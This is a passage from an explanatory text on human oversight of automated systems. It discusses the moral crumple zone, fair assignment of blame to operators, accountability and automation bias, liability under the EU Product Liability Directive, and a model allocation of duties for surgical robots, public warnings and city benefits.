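South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law more closely. It covers "high-impact" AI, including AI used in medical devices and in public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for services. Operators must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. The Act describes supervision in less detail than Article 14 and does not mention automation bias. Public warnings are not on its list of uses either, though the government can add to the list by decree.

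### The moral crumple zone

Laws that require an overseer also create someone to blame. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the machine and its maker. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators blamed the operators heavily, although a light on the control panel had misled the operators about whether a valve was closed.

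We can judge whether blame is fair by asking what the person knew, what they could change and how long they had. The table applies these questions to three people from earlier examples.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon whose robot moves towards the wrong duct at 10 mm per second | The live image, but not the next movement | They could stop the robot | Half a second |
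| Los Angeles officer who sent the wildfire alert | The correct map, but not that the software had lost it | The target area, and whether to send the alert | Minutes |
| Michigan investigator who confirmed a fraud finding | The computer's finding and the averaged wages | The finding, after a call to the claimant | Probably days, shared with many other files |

The surgeon had the authority to prevent the injury but not the time. Blaming them for that half second would be unfair, unless they had carelessly confirmed the wrong duct beforehand. The officer had time, but an extra hour with the same screen would not have revealed the missing boundary. The investigator is the most responsible of the three, because they could have made a phone call, which would often have exposed the mistake. But the agency chose to average wages, and its managers could have corrected that method for everyone at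 once.

We should also apply the test to the period before an emergency. The Kerr County officials who slept through the flash flood warning could not respond to it, but they had about half a day after the earlier flood watch to put someone on duty.

Elish's theory does not predict every case. Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent the false missile alert, as she might expect, but the head of the agency also resigned. In Valencia, the judge is investigating a former minister and her deputy. Blame can reach senior officials when records show who had the power to decide.

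### Does responsibility keep people attentive?

The main argument for holding individuals responsible is that they check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation bias errors than the others. Accountability for something else, such as response time, did not have this effect.

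But those participants could detect the aid's errors by reading other instruments. Accountability gave them a reason to use information they already had. It would not have helped the Los Angeles officer, who had no such information, or made the surgeon react faster. An organisation should therefore hold reviewers responsible for skipping a check they could have made, and managers responsible for the caseload, the training and the information on the screen.

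Greater involvement makes it more reasonable to hold a person responsible but makes the result harder to explain. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. A surgeon who corrects a robot 30 times in an operation substantially influences the outcome. But if the patient is injured and there is no record of each correction, nobody may be able to tell whether the last one caused the injury.

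### Who is liable

Liability, the legal duty to compensate, usually falls on three parties for different reasons. The maker is liable for a defective product. The hospital or authority is liable for poor organisation and often for its employees' mistakes. The operator may be personally liable for negligence, acting less carefully than a competent colleague would. In many countries, a citizen harmed by an official has to claim against the state instead of the official.

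The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes makers' liability for products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

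The directive also limits the moral crumple zone. A mistake by someone else that contributed to the injury does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Suppose a robot's stop function is defective, the surgeon also reacts too slowly, and the patient's damages come to €100,000. The patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

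This helps patients much more than benefit claimants. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a missing benefit payment. A claimant may instead seek compensation under the GDPR, if the city broke data protection law, or under national rules on the liability of public authorities.

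Victims of a failed warning are in the weakest position. They have to show that a timely alert would have reached them and that they would have acted on it. Governments may also have legal protection. In the United States, for example, people generally cannot sue federal agencies over policy choices, which could include where to set the threshold for an alert.

### A model allocation of duties

Organisations can settle many of these questions before anything goes wrong. The allocation below goes beyond what the law requires.

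| Duty | Surgical robot | Public warning | City benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | The surgeon or anyone on the bedside team | The duty officer, without asking a superior | A named official for the whole system, and any caseworker for a single decision |
| Keep the logs | The hospital, with technical data from the maker | The warning centre | The city, with a copy outside the benefits department |
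| Investigate | A safety body independent of the hospital and maker | An agency outside the warning centre | An auditor or ombudsman |
| Compensate first | The hospital | The government responsible for the warning | The city |

The person authorised to stop the system should not need to prove a fault first, and managers should not punish a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. In a warning centre, the officer should be able to disconnect one faulty sensor or cancel one alert without shutting down the whole system, which would leave everyone without warnings.

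The logs should record what the software proposed, what the reviewer could see, what the reviewer did and when. Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is often too short. Martin, the Michigan claimant, needed a year and a half to clear her name. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. An organisation should keep the logs of disputed or harmful decisions for as long as a claim is possible, and delete the rest earlier to protect people's privacy. Keeping a copy outside the department also guards against deletion, a problem the judge in Valencia faced with a key official's messages.

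Investigators need access to the maker's data as well as to the staff. They should examine the software, the data and the working conditions before judging the operator. They should also look for other people affected by the same fault. In Michigan, this would have meant searching for every case with averaged wages as soon as one claimant showed that the method was wrong.

The institution should compensate the person harmed first, then settle with the maker how to split the cost. A patient cannot easily find out whether the software or the surgeon failed, and a family without income cannot wait for a city and its supplier to settle who is responsible. The purchase contract should therefore give the institution the right to recover money from the maker and access to the technical records it would need to prove its case.
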